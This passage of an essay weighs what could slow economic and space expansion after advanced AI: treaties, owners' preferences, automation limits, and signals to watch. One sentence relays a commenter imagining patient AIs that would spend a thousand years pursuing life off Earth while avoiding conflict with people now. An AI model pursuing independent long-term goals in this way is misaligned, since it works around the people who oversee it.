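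Licensing disputes would probably delay expansion by years, and a treaty that the main launching countries kept could delay it by decades. One dissenter with large rockets would defeat the treaty unless the others were willing to stop it. However, competition doesn't always speed up expansion, because a dissenter with anti-satellite weapons could also end a period of fast growth in space.

### Owners who want something else

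Rich people might spend their wealth on virtual worlds, care from other people or safety instead of factories in orbit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites a 2024 argument for caution by Jones, which holds that if each extra dollar adds less to well-being and the total gain has an upper limit, no amount of growth can make up for even a small chance of extinction. But the economist Phil Trammell says in an interview with Epoch AI that new goods can reverse the usual pattern, in which people become more willing to give up consumption for safety as they get richer.

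AI systems might be patient too. A commenter on Forethought's study of data centers imagines AIs that don't care about time and would spend a thousand years building toward a life off Earth rather than risk a conflict with people now.

A preference for virtual goods might still increase demand for solar panels in orbit, because those goods need chips and power. Better chips can't reduce this energy use indefinitely. Naudé notes that erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so if the number of operations keeps doubling, energy use must eventually grow too. Patience can also favor expansion, because an owner who cares about the distant future has more reason to reinvest than to consume. Binder calculates that an automated economy's output would double every 20 months even if people consumed half of it.

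Erdil and Besiroglu consider a milder version, in which people insist on human therapists, teachers and chess players. They guess that this preference covers 5% to 10% of present tasks, which still leaves room for output to grow a thousandfold or more. The preference also wouldn't limit energy use, chip production or military strength.

Of these obstacles, only a preference against expanding could delay expansion indefinitely, and nearly everyone would have to share it. Suppose the owners of 99.9% of industry stand still while the owner of the other 0.1% doubles its industry every three years. After 30 years the two are about equal. The cautious majority could prevent this only by enforcing its preference on the dissenter.

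### What would count as evidence

| Argument for slow expansion | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital earns more on Earth | Companies drop orbital projects once they can get power and permits on the ground | Companies pay extra to build in orbit while good sites on the ground are still available |
| Some jobs resist automation | AI does most office work, but the output of robots, machine tools and power plants grows only a few percent a year | Factories multiply their output without hiring, and electricity generation doubles within about four years |
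| Governments restrain one another | Launching countries keep to a shared limit after it starts costing them money | Launch companies move to countries with looser rules, or governments raise their caps to keep up with rivals |
| Owners want something else | Owners of automated factories spend most of the income on consumption or safety for years | They reinvest most of it, or one of them starts building in space while the rest object |

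We should learn earliest from figures for electricity and machine tools, because statistical agencies already publish them. A shared launch limit would take longest to judge, since countries can easily comply until they want to launch more than it allows.
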